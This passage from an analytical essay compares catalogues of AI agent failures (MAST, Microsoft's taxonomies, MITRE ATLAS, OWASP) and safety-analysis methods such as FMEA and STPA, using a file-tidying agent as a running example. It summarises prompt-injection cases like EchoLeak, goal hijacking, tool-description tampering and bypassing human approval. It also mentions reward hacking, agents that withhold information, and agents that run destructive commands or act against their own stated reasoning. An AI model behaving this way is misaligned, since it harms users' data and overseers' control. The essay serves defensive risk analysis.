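The annotators then used a method qualitative researchers call open coding, in which they marked each passage where something went wrong, labelled it, and compared the label with the ones they already had. They stopped when further traces produced no new kinds of failure. This took each annotator more than 20 hours. Three annotators then labelled small batches of traces independently. After the first batch, they disagreed about what the labels meant, so they revised the list by splitting some failure modes, merging others and rewriting definitions.

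Cemri and colleagues sorted the failures into 14 modes in three groups. The average trace ran to more than 15,000 lines, which made it impractical to read many more by hand, so they gave OpenAI's o1 model the definitions with examples and used it to label a larger collection, which eventually reached 1,642 traces. The labelling cost about $1.80 per trace. The collection includes traces from two frameworks that were not used in the original coding, Magentic-One and OpenManus.

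### The fourteen modes

| Group | Mode | What goes wrong | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobey task specification | The agents break the task's requirements | 11.8% |
| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | The agents redo finished steps | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | Recent context disappears | 2.8% |
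| | Unaware of termination conditions | The agents don't recognise when to stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts for no reason | 2.2% |
| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead on unclear information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | The work drifts from its goal | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent keeps back something others need | 0.8% |
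| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards advice or data | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent's action contradicts its reasoning | 13.2% |
| Task verification | Premature termination | The run ends before the work is done | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Nobody checks the result properly | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | A check passes something wrong | 9.1% |

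The groups account for 44.2%, 32.3% and 23.5% of the labels.

Step repetition is the most common failure mode. An April 2025 version of the study attributed it to rigid turn settings. For example, a framework that prescribes five rounds of review will make a programmer agent and a reviewer agent complete all five, even if they settle everything by the second.

In a reasoning-action mismatch, an agent might write that it must read a tool's documentation before trying again, and then call the tool again without reading it. This failure is hard to catch by monitoring the agent's stated reasoning, because that reasoning looks fine.

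Agents that are unaware of termination conditions keep talking or working after they have met the goal or clearly can't meet it. The task may still succeed, but it uses more compute than necessary.

The percentages add up to 100, so they are shares of labels, not of traces. Cemri and colleagues found step repetition in 196 of 200 traces from CodeLlama-7b, a small open model from 2023. But those traces received 1,381 labels, nearly seven each, so step repetition makes up only 14% of CodeLlama's labels. The 200 traces from a stronger open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, received 506 labels. A weak model therefore affects the overall percentages more than a better one with the same number of runs.

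### Overlapping labels

MAST drops ODC's rule of one label per case, since a trace can show several failure modes. In an appendix, Cemri and colleagues found low correlations between the three groups of modes, from 0.17 to 0.32, which they take as evidence that the groups capture different things. Correlations between individual modes reached 0.63. The researchers warn that an automatic labeller may confuse modes with similar symptoms even when the root causes differ.

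One failure can also lead to another, so confusion isn't the only possible reason. When Qwen ran in ChatDev, 96 of 100 traces showed step repetition and 94 showed agents unaware of when to stop, so at least 90 traces had both. Agents that don't stop tend to repeat themselves, and a single missing stopping rule could have produced most of both counts. A developer who added the two counts would overestimate how much there was to fix.

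*AgentRx* (2026) avoids some of this by labelling only the critical failure in each run, with categories that are mutually exclusive at that step. This brings the counts closer to ODC's, but someone has to decide which failure was critical.

### From "specification issues" to "system design issues"

The original preprint, from March 2025, called the first group "specification and system design failures". The April version shortened this to "specification issues", and the version at the NeurIPS conference in late 2025 calls it "system design issues". The five modes in the group kept their names between April and the conference, so the latest change shouldn't affect how anyone labels a trace. But the new name does imply a different cause. "Specification" suggests a poorly written prompt or role description, which a developer would start by rewriting, while "system design" points to the framework,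 including its turn limits, memory and stopping rules.

Both group names imply a cause, although the modes mostly describe symptoms. The April version acknowledged this for disobeyed specifications, which it traced to four possible causes: a flawed system design, a poor prompt, a model that misunderstands the instruction, or a model that understands it and still doesn't comply. The last two are faults of the model, and neither group name covers them.

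The results with the two open models show how hard it is to assign blame. The table gives the number of traces, out of 100, in which the agents were unaware of termination conditions.

| Model | In ChatDev | In MetaGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 94 | 3 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 97 | 76 |

For Qwen, the count depends almost entirely on the framework, which supports the new name. But within MetaGPT, replacing Qwen with CodeLlama raises the count from 3 to 76, so there the model looks responsible. Cemri and colleagues also point out that they raised success rates by redesigning systems without changing the model. This shows that design can prevent some failures, but not that design caused them, since a good design can make up for a weak model.

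The new name is probably better because it covers lost history and missing stopping rules, which have little to do with how anyone specified the task. Still, a developer should treat the name as a suggestion about where to look.

Some later writers have not adopted it. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still uses the name "Specification Issues" and the April version's share of 41.77%, and describes MAST as a taxonomy of design-time failures such as ambiguous prompts. That description hardly fits failures such as one agent ignoring another agent during a run. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, uses the original March 2025 name.

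### A record of 2024 and 2025

The models behind MAST's traces include GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the two open models, all several generations old by late 2026. The seven frameworks are open-source, because commercial products such as Manus don't provide full traces. The frequencies are best read as a record of how these systems behaved when the traces were collected.

The failure frequencies depended on which traces the researchers collected. When the data grew from just over 200 traces to 1,642, failing to ask for clarification fell from 11.65% of labels to 6.8% and dropped out of the top three. Step repetition and reasoning-action mismatch remained first and second.

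The mix of failures also varies with the task and the framework. When AG2 ran on GPT-4o, system design issues made up about 24% of the labels on school maths problems and 39% on Olympiad problems. With GPT-4o in both frameworks, MetaGPT had far fewer system design and misalignment failures than ChatDev but considerably more verification failures. Cemri and colleagues suggest that ChatDev does better on verification because it has separate testing and review phases. A team that set its priorities by MAST's overall ranking could easily work on the wrong problems.

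### Frequent failures and harmful ones

Counting failures also doesn't show whether the common ones do much damage. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs of ChatDev and MetaGPT. In ChatDev, step repetition appeared in 20% of successful runs and 20% of failed ones. In MetaGPT, agents disobeyed the task specification in 33.3% of successful runs but only 16.7% of failed ones. Information withholding appeared only in failed runs, and they list it among the "fatal" modes. But the percentages are consistent with 30 runs per framework, in which case information withholding would have occurred only once in each framework.

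*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) made the same comparison for agents that diagnose IT incidents. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect verification appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones, while step repetition appeared in 71% and 59%. Incorrect verification was much more closely tied to failure, but a developer who started with the most frequent mode would have worked on repetition. Cemri and colleagues had classed incorrect verification as non-fatal because it was common in their successful runs, so a mode's importance seems to vary between systems.

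This comparison is more useful than a frequency table, and any team with a few hundred labelled runs can make it. It doesn't prove that the faulty checks caused the failures, because an agent produces more wrong answers on hard problems and so has more chances to approve one.

The same study also shows how easily old frequencies can be mistaken for new ones. Jha and colleagues present a chart of MAST modes with "prevalence rates across our trajectories", but all 14 rates match MAST's published percentages after rounding. That could hardly happen by chance, so the rates almost certainly describe ChatDev, MetaGPT and the other systems in the MAST study, not IBM's incident agents. Jha and colleagues nevertheless cite the group totals as a reason for their own design, which moves control of the investigation from the model into ordinary software. Their separate comparison of failed and successful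 runs supports the design better.

### MAST in later research

Other researchers in 2026 have mostly used MAST as a starting point. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) uses it unchanged to describe errors in systems that learn how to arrange their agents. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) adapts it to single agents that operate a computer by removing the modes that need a second agent and turning communication failures into failures to carry information from one step to the next. It also splits step repetition into failures to replan and ignored feedback, which comes closer to describing a mechanism.

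*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) compares MAST with failures among agents that belong to different owners and keep their own private records. Step repetition, lost history and conversation resets have no counterpart there, because MAST defines them in terms of a shared process. MAST's most common failure mode, step repetition, is therefore partly a product of the architecture its authors studied. MAST also lacks categories for many of the failures reported in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026).

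The best recent example of the method is *Ask Your Advisor*, by Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026). They paired a cheap model, which does the work, with a stronger one that gives advice, and trained a small controller, ARIA, to decide when to ask for it. On a set of software repair tasks, the cheap model solved 18% alone and 48% with ARIA. They also used a language model to apply MAST to more than 1,600 failed runs across all their experiments, giving each run one primary label and any others that applied.

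Verification failures made up 86% of the cheap model's failures on the repair tasks when it worked alone, but 34% under ARIA. The most common remaining failure was ignored input, at 58%. In the cases that the researchers checked by hand, the cheap model had received the relevant advice but took no corrective action and declared the task finished. The labels suggest working on how the model uses advice, whereas a developer who saw only the success rate might have tried to improve the timing of the advice further.

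Across all the experiments, ignored input accounted for 17.3% of failures, compared with 1.9% in MAST's own data. This must be partly because a system built around advice has more advice to ignore. When the agents' own coordinator decided when to consult the stronger model, it did so less than once per task on average, and ignored input was never the primary failure on the repair tasks. Sowietzki and colleagues therefore use the labels to describe the whole system, not to assign causes. Their counts don't explain why the cheap model disregards the advice. It may not understand the advice, or the advice may get lost in the rest of the conversation, and each problem would need a different fix.

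## The case for catalogues as a shared vocabulary

The developer who fixes a fault, the security team that tests the fix, the auditor who checks the records and the regulator who asks about them all need to know that they are discussing the same problem. For people who value catalogues as a shared vocabulary, a list that makes this possible is useful even if its categories overlap or leave things out. Counting failures requires categories that don't overlap, but people can refer to a failure using cruder ones.

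The vocabulary for agents is far from settled. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of public reports, includes a June 2025 demonstration known as EchoLeak. Researchers showed that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, leak data without the user clicking on anything in the email. Most security writers would call this indirect prompt injection. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues) uses Microsoft's term, cross-domain prompt injection or "XPIA". *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), from a non-profit that publishes well-known lists of security risks, gives EchoLeak as an example of "Agent Goal Hijack". An engineer who searches for one of these names can miss reports that use the others.

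### Microsoft's 2019 list

Microsoft has published lists of AI failures since 2019. It compiled the first, *Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019), with researchers at Harvard. Over 200 papers on attacks against machine learning had appeared in two years, and practitioners couldn't keep up. The list has 11 intentional failures, which an attacker causes, such as poisoning (contaminating the training data). It also has six unintentional ones, such as reward hacking, in which a system exploits a mismatch between the stated reward and the true one.

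Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted a "common vernacular" for developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers. They tested an early version of their taxonomy with teams across Microsoft and 23 outside partners, and noticed that developers and lawyers kept translating the new failures into familiar software attacks such as data theft. Those comparisons can mislead. In model stealing, for example, the attacker rebuilds a model by sending it queries and studying the answers. Researchers copied a credit-risk model this way in ten minutes without breaking into anything, using 1,150 queries that any customer could have sent.

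The list records whether each of its 11 attacks violates the usual technical notion of authorised access, and seven don't. An engineer can conclude that a login page won't stop those seven, and a lawyer can conclude that a law against unauthorised access may not cover them.

Siva Kumar and colleagues report that Microsoft changed its development process across the company as a result. Engineers who build machine-learning systems now have a threat model, an analysis of how someone might attack the system, to work through before release. Incident responders have a standard way to classify the new vulnerabilities, and a "bug bar" for rating them alongside ordinary software flaws. This is the clearest account of an organisation using such a list, but it comes from the people who wrote the list, and they don't report whether the changes prevented any failures.

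The categories were crude. In *Failure Modes in ML*, posted to a mailing list for safety engineers, Pai (2019) pointed out that some entries are failures of a machine-learning component, while others are failures of the process that produced it and could cause the first kind. "Incomplete testing", for example, is a process failure. Mixing the two would make a count unreliable, but it does less harm to a vocabulary, because people can still recognise incomplete testing and talk about it.

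### The threat matrix and MITRE ATLAS

In 2020 Microsoft joined MITRE, an American non-profit that maintains several security catalogues, and 11 other organisations to publish the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. They copied the layout of ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacks on ordinary computer networks, which groups attackers' techniques by goal. In *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020), Microsoft explained that security analysts already used ATT&CK, so they wouldn't have to learn a new framework. Dark Reading's *Microsoft & Others Catalog Threats to Machine Learning Systems* cites a 2020 survey in which over 80% of companies used ATT&CK in their security response programmes.

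In a Microsoft survey, 25 of 28 businesses lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems, which suggested that analysts needed help. Microsoft and MITRE started the matrix with attacks they had confirmed would work against systems in real use.

The matrix later became MITRE ATLAS. By November 2025 it had grown to 16 tactics and 84 techniques, according to *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026). *CORTEX* (2025) relays a criticism that ATLAS classifies threats well but doesn't rank them or weigh their impact. The lack of a ranking would be a problem for a manager deciding what to fix first, but two analysts wouldn't need one to describe the same attack.

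### The 2025 agent taxonomy and its revision

Microsoft's AI Red Team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, published the taxonomy by Bryan and colleagues in April 2025. It lists 27 failure modes. Ten are "novel", meaning unique to agents, and the other 17 also occur in other AI systems but matter more in agents. The taxonomy separates security failures from safety failures, which harm users or society. The runaway coding agent would come under "resource exhaustion", an existing security failure.

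The team interviewed outside developers of agents and consulted groups across Microsoft. It also reviewed existing systems by trying to make them fail, reading their code and examining their threat models. It then produced a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) of current agents and ones that people expected to build.

Microsoft's accounts of this evidence differ in emphasis. When Microsoft announced the taxonomy, it listed red teaming of its own agents first among the sources. *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems*, which introduced the June 2026 revision, described the first version as "largely forward-looking". The later description is probably more accurate, because an analysis of agents that don't exist yet has to rely on foresight.

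Microsoft gave four reasons for the revision:

- Open-source agents had spread quickly. OpenClaw, launched in January 2026, collected over 336,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub, and an early audit found 512 vulnerabilities in it.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP) had become the usual way to connect models to outside tools, and 2025 brought 99 published vulnerabilities in related software.
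- Computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would, had moved from research into production.
- The red team had spent twelve months attacking deployed agents.

The revision added seven failure modes.

| Addition | What happens | Why Microsoft added it |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic supply chain compromise | A third-party plugin, tool or prompt template carries instructions that change the agent's behaviour | The attack needs no malicious code |
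| Goal hijacking | Instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent's goal | The first version didn't separate this clearly from agent compromise |
| Inter-agent trust escalation | A compromised agent gives another agent a false identity or inflated permissions | Agents that delegate work may not check such claims |
| Computer-use agent visual attack | Something on the screen carries instructions that a person wouldn't notice | The first version had no real equivalent |
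| Session context contamination | Data planted early in a session biases later steps | No single step triggers a safeguard |
| MCP and plugin abuse | A malicious server tampers with tool descriptions or overrides trusted servers | The first version predated the common protocols |
| Capability or architecture disclosure | The agent reveals its tools, prompt structure or approval rules | Attackers use the details to plan further attacks |

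Bypassing human approval was the failure mode that the red team exploited most consistently. Microsoft's post describes frequencies only in words such as "high", so outsiders can't tell how often each added failure mode occurred. The company also reports that the year's work showed that some of its earlier predictions were wrong, but the post doesn't identify them.

### The OWASP list and the Common Weakness Enumeration

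OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, with entries coded from ASI01 (Agent Goal Hijack) to ASI10 (Rogue Agents). A volunteer project chooses the entries after wide consultation. OWASP (2025) counts over 100 contributors, and Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, names banks, regulators, cloud companies and security vendors among the participants.

The expert board that reviewed the list included people from the US standards agency NIST, the Alan Turing Institute and Cisco, as well as Peter Bryan, who led Microsoft's taxonomy, and a colleague from the same red team. The two lists are therefore not independent, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. However, the overlap is useful for a shared vocabulary, because the same people can keep the terms consistent.

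The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is older and much larger, with hundreds of types of flaw in software and hardware. Outsiders can propose entries, but editors at MITRE, which maintains the list, decide what goes in and where it belongs in the hierarchy. An entry's number identifies it but doesn't indicate its importance. MITRE publishes a separate yearly ranking, the CWE Top 25, based on how often each weakness appears in public vulnerability records and how severe those vulnerabilities are.

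OWASP relies more on judgement. Sotiropoulos describes the agentic list as a mixture of real incidents and expert views, and the two can diverge widely. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports on the August 2026 edition of a sister list for applications built on language models. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first for the third year running, but it wouldn't have made the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP attributes this to teams working hard to stop injections, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases.

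OWASP's explanation is plausible, and public records do have large gaps. Kumar and colleagues warn that counts in their registry depend on who publishes, with a single research site as the largest source. But the same explanation could be used to explain away almost any difference between opinion and incidents. A formula like MITRE's can at least be checked, though it relies on the same incomplete records.

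The CWE's identifiers are also more stable than those on OWASP's list for language-model applications, where LLM09 was "Overreliance" in the 2023–24 edition and "Misinformation" in the 2025 edition. An audit report that cites LLM09 without a year is ambiguous. Names also vary within a single source. Sotiropoulos's January 2026 slides call the first agentic entry both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack".

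### How well the lists match

Five of Microsoft's seven additions have close counterparts in the OWASP agentic list, which came out about six months earlier. Goal hijacking matches "Agent Goal Hijack", and session context contamination matches "Memory and Context Poisoning". Inter-agent trust escalation fits under "Identity and Privilege Abuse", which covers agents that impersonate one another. Supply chain compromise and MCP abuse fit under "Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities". Visual attacks have no separate entry, though many would count as goal hijacks. Capability disclosure is closest to "System Prompt Leakage" on the 2025 list for language-model applications.

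Two catalogues can use the same name for different failures. Cisco's *Evolving With Agentic Risk* explains that the first version of the company's taxonomy used "Goal Hijacking" for prompt injection in general. Microsoft uses the term more narrowly, for attacks that redirect an agent's goal without fully compromising the agent. If a Cisco customer and a Microsoft customer both report goal hijacking, they may have had different problems.

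People can apply even the same code differently. Sotiropoulos describes "Tool Misuse and Exploitation" (ASI02) as the result of manipulated prompts or poor control of privileges, which seems to exclude the runaway coding agent, since nobody attacked it. Kumar and colleagues assign ASI02 whenever an agent uses a legitimate tool unsafely within its privileges, which could include the coding agent's loop.

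Tables that translate between lists need checking for the same reason. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which proposes access controls for agents, maps eight classes of attack onto OWASP's language-model list, ATLAS and Cisco's taxonomy. One class, tampering with the record of what an agent did, has no matching category in any of the three. The table matches resource exhaustion only to Cisco's "model denial of service", although OWASP's 2025 list includes "Unbounded Consumption". A developer who trusted the table would wrongly conclude that OWASP's list didn't cover resource exhaustion.

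The work of Kumar and colleagues is better evidence for the shared-vocabulary view. Their registry has 487 records, of which 451 fall within the scope of OWASP's agentic list. Those 451 carry 964 codes, and 350 have more than one. Adding up the codes to rank the risks would be a mistake with so much overlap, and Kumar and colleagues decline to do so. They use the codes as an index, where overlap helps because readers can find an incident involving both memory poisoning and stolen credentials by looking up either one.

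### When categories become infrastructure

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star argue that a classification such as the International Classification of Diseases can become infrastructure once forms, databases and budgets depend on it. People then stop noticing that somebody chose the categories, and whatever doesn't fit tends to disappear from the records. One of their cases, a classification of nursing work, drew attention to tasks that hospitals had overlooked, but work that was hard to categorize could become even easier to ignore.

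Lists of agent failures are starting to serve as a shared vocabulary, and they already affect testing. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports its attack tests against 25 OWASP categories, with 11 represented and three partly covered. This helps readers see what the tests leave out. But a category counts as represented after only one type of attack, so a researcher who wanted a better score would gain more from one test in an empty category than from ten in a category already represented, and nothing from testing a failure that OWASP hasn't named.

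What people record also depends on the fields available. Kumar and colleagues have a field for failures that no attacker triggered, and they recorded 92, of which 87 did real harm. The failures include destructive commands that agents issued without outside prompting. All 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a set of tests for prompt injection, involve an attacker. A registry with a field only for the type of attack would have no place for the 92 failures, and nobody comparing it with InjecAgent would see the gap.

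The categories may also influence security spending and insurance payouts. OWASP launched its agentic list together with "Mitigation Accelerators", a partnership with Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research to turn research into controls. The security vendor PointGuard AI advertises a product that maps directly onto the list, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* compares threat catalogues with what insurance products cover. If insurers wrote such categories into their policies, whether a company gets paid could depend on how an incident is labelled, and ambiguous names would matter much more than they do in a conversation between engineers.

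### Checklists and new names

There is more evidence that organisations cite these lists than of how they use them. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario report that Amazon Web Services and Microsoft refer to OWASP's earlier guide to agent threats or build it into products. PointGuard AI states that procurement, audit and incident-response programmes are adopting the agentic list as their default reference, but gives no figures. Cisco has a rival taxonomy, and so little reason to praise OWASP, but its *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) credits both OWASP lists with turning scattered research into testable categories that help with threat modelling and red teaming. It also finds the lists narrow and hard to turn into controls.

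Trent (2026), in *Operationalizing the OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, tries to supply what Cisco finds missing, with controls, warning signs and governance checkpoints for every entry. A small team without a security specialist would probably welcome these additions, but they also turn the list into a compliance checklist, which is the main objection to the shared-vocabulary view. A team that has to show an auditor ten completed entries may stop looking for other failures once it has them. OWASP adds to the pressure with an "Agentic Adoption Challenge" that offers recognition and certification to organisations that put the list into practice, though a company could do well in the challenge and still have an agent use up its budget in a retry loop.

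Scores can be misused in the same way. In *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems*, Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty (2026) rated 16 security frameworks against 193 threats. They drafted the list of threats with generative AI and had an expert review it. OWASP's agentic work came first with 65.3% "coverage", yet they also report that no framework covers a majority of any single category of threat. The two results probably conflict because they scored each threat from one to three and divided the average by three, which would give 33% to a framework that covered nothing. A buyer who saw only the headline figure would think that OWASP had dealt with two thirds of the threats.

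Microsoft's reply to the objection is that its taxonomy is "a threat modeling tool, not a compliance checklist". A team should ask of each failure mode whether it can occur in its own system, under what conditions, and whether any control would detect or prevent it. For the coding agent, resource exhaustion can occur whenever the test server stops responding, and a cap on attempts would contain it. An agent without a memory doesn't need a defence against memory poisoning, so its team can leave that entry blank.

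The reply describes well how to use the taxonomy, but other people may not use it that way. Microsoft's own advice is inconsistent. The same post tells red teams to treat all seven additions as "mandatory coverage areas", which many teams will presumably turn into a checklist.

The other part of the objection is that a publisher gets attention for naming a new risk and may have a remedy to sell. Microsoft, Cisco and PointGuard AI all sell security products. So does the employer of Kumar and colleagues, who disclose this as a conflict of interest. OWASP doesn't sell products, but it uses the launch of its list to appeal for sponsors.

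These incentives favour adding names over removing them. Microsoft's post announces seven additions and no deletions, even though some of the original predictions had failed. Two of the additions, supply chain compromise and MCP abuse, overlap where a third party tampers with a tool's description. Cisco's second version also adds a new group, "Agentic Autonomy Failures", but it merges prompt injection with jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its safety rules), which the first version had kept separate.

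New names can also be useful. The developers and lawyers in the 2019 trial went wrong because they used old names for new problems. A reasonable test of a new name is whether it leads to a different fix. "Agentic supply chain compromise" meets this test because a scanner that looks for malicious code won't find a plugin that does harm only through an instruction in plain English. Microsoft recommends searching tool descriptions for hidden instructions, which few teams would have done for ordinary software.

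"Inter-agent trust escalation" is more doubtful. Microsoft acknowledges that it resembles the "confused deputy", a long-known flaw in which a program with special permissions is tricked into misusing them. Microsoft sees the difference as the attacker's use of natural language to confuse the program. But its main proposed remedy is to verify each agent's identity cryptographically and ignore what the agent claims about its own role. Security engineers already do this with ordinary services, and they might have reached the same remedy sooner if the problem had kept its old name.

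## The case for analysing the system instead of consulting a list

A catalogue of failures records what went wrong in other people's systems. Safety engineers in aviation, chemicals and medicine usually start from their own system instead, and work through its design methodically to find what could go wrong, whether or not the problem already has a name. The oldest of their common methods, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), dates from the late 1950s. Chemical engineers added the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) in the 1960s. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology has developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) since 2004, and its supporters argue that the older methods miss a class of accidents.

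Suppose a team has an agent tidy its shared document folder every morning. The folder's owner has told the agent to delete drafts that nobody has opened for 90 days. The agent has one tool that lists files and another that deletes them, and a separate job backs up the folder every night. Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* that many developers let coding agents act with little oversight and accept the risk of accidental file deletion.

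### FMEA and the risk priority number

An FMEA starts with the parts and works upwards. In the procedure described by Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017) in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, the analyst divides the system into components, writes down what each one is for, and lists the ways it could fail, with their causes and effects. The analyst then scores each failure mode and proposes countermeasures. NASA notes in its software handbook that this requires a fairly detailed design, so a team still choosing an architecture can complete only a preliminary version. FMEA also produces a list of failure modes, and Microsoft's red team used it to build its 2025 taxonomy. But when a team runs its own FMEA, the entries come from the system it is studying.

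Part of the worksheet for the file agent might look like this, with invented scores from 1 to 10.

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Priority number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listing tool | Returns only the first 1,000 files | Old drafts stay in the folder | 2 | 5 | 4 | 40 |
| Model | Mistakes a final report for a draft | The team has to restore or rewrite the report | 7 | 4 | 5 | 140 |
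| Delete tool | Follows a shortcut out of the folder | Another department loses its records for good | 10 | 2 | 7 | 140 |
| Backup job | Stops running without warning | Nobody can restore deleted files | 8 | 2 | 6 | 96 |

The last column is the risk priority number, the product of the three scores:

$$\text{RPN} = S \times O \times D$$

A high detection score means that the failure is hard to catch before it does harm. (Sulaman and colleagues print their detection scale the other way round, which would give easily caught failures a higher priority. This is presumably a slip.)

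Two rows score 140 (7 × 4 × 5 and 10 × 2 × 7), but the risks are very different. The model's mistake is a nuisance that will happen now and then, and somebody will often notice it. The delete tool's fault is rare, but it destroys another department's records, probably before anyone notices. A team that works through the list by priority number has no reason to deal with the delete tool first. This is partly because the scores are only ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 5, but not necessarily twice as bad, so multiplying the scores produces a number that looks more exact than it is.

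The scores also depend on judgement. Severity ratings in lists of agent failures have the same weakness, and *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that its ratings are illustrative assessments, not validated risk scores.

Hospitals have a partial remedy. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* (Hindmarsh, Dieterich and colleagues, 2025) lists several teams that treat a failure mode as high-risk if either its priority number or its severity passes a threshold. A Japanese team selected the top 20% of failure modes by priority number, plus any with a severity above 7. Of the resulting 49 high-risk failure modes, 18 qualified on severity alone. Under this rule, the delete tool's fault would count as high-risk whatever its priority number, while the model's mistake would count only if its priority number were high enough.

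### Guide words in HAZOP

A HAZOP team, usually five or six members and a leader, divides the design into sections, states what each section should do, and uses a fixed set of guide words to think of ways it could do something else. In a chemical plant, for example, the team might apply "no" to "flow" and ask what happens if a pump stops, then apply "reverse" and ask what happens if liquid runs back up the pipe.

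The same words apply to the instruction to delete old drafts. "No" suggests an agent that deletes nothing, "more" suggests one that deletes files less than 90 days old, and "other than" suggests one that moves or renames files instead. The team then looks for the causes and consequences of each deviation.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022) describes HAZOP as easier to conduct than STPA and clearer to communicate. But HAZOP is a search for deviations, so the team has to know what was supposed to happen. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) therefore decided against it when they analysed a coding agent in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. HAZOP assumes well-defined steps, each with a clear intention, and an agent often chooses its next step as it goes.

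### Accidents in which no part fails

In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), Leveson argues that accidents can result from interactions among parts that each work as specified. Even a complete list of part failures will miss such an accident, because no part failed.

The European lander Schiaparelli, which crashed on Mars in 2016, is a favourite example. A sensor that measured the lander's rotation stayed at its maximum reading for about a second, longer than the designers had expected. The navigation software calculated from this reading that the lander was below ground level. The software therefore released the parachute and soon shut off the thrusters, as it should after a landing, while the lander was still more than three kilometres up. More reliable parts would not have helped, because each part worked as designed.

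Adding backup components may not help either. When NASA flight-tested an experimental aircraft with two versions of its control software, the control software worked perfectly, and every software problem came from the system that managed the two versions.

Leveson therefore treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when the people and machines in charge of a process fail to keep it within safe limits, and a broken part is only one possible reason. The argument seems to suit agents well, because developers give them tools that are harmless separately and let the model combine them. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub in which injected instructions led an agent to read private files and then publish their contents, although reading files and publishing code are both ordinary tasks for a coding agent.

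*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from tests of agents, attributing their failures more to the structure of the control loop than to isolated model errors. An agent may write that an action breaks the rules and then carry it out, because nothing in the loop makes its tool calls consistent with what it has written.

The argument is harder to apply to the model itself. Engineers can check whether a sensor met its specification, but nobody has a specification of a language model precise enough to tell whether a bad decision was the model's failure or the result of the input it got from the rest of the system. This is a bigger problem for an FMEA, because a row that reads "the model makes a bad decision" could cover almost anything.

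### The four steps of STPA

Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set out four steps. For the file agent, they might go like this:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis: the losses to prevent, the hazards that could lead to them, and the boundary of the system. The team doesn't want to lose work that somebody needs, or to keep personal data longer than the law allows. One hazard is that a file somebody needs has no up-to-date copy.
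2. Draw the control structure, which shows who gives commands to whom and what feedback they get. The owner instructs the agent, the agent sends delete commands to the storage service, and the service returns a list of files with dates. Colleagues also open and edit files, but they send no feedback to the agent.
3. Identify unsafe control actions, by going through each command and considering four ways in which it could be unsafe.
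4. Identify loss scenarios, which explain how each unsafe action could come about.

The four kinds of unsafe control action in step 3 are always the same.

| Kind | Example for the command "delete this file" |
|---|---|
| Not given when safety requires it | The agent keeps a file of personal data that the team must erase |
| Given when it is unsafe | The agent deletes a file that a colleague is editing |
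| Given too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent deletes a draft before the final version has finished uploading |
| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The agent goes on deleting after the owner has told it to stop |

Step 4 relies on the idea of a process model, which is what a controller believes about the thing it controls. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) says that accidents often occur when those beliefs are wrong. The analyst therefore looks for ways the agent could come to believe that nobody needs a file when somebody does.

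At nine o'clock the agent lists the folder and marks for deletion a budget draft that nobody has opened since the spring. Five minutes later a colleague opens the draft and starts revising it. The agent works through several thousand other files first, and by eleven it has reached the draft and deleted it. The list was accurate when the tool produced it, the model applied the owner's rule correctly, the delete tool removed the right file, and the colleague was entitled to edit it. The backup has only last night's version, so the colleague's revisions from that morning are lost.

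This is easy to fix. The harness should check each file's date again immediately before deleting it, and skip the file if anyone has opened it since the agent made its list.

### What each method misses in the file agent

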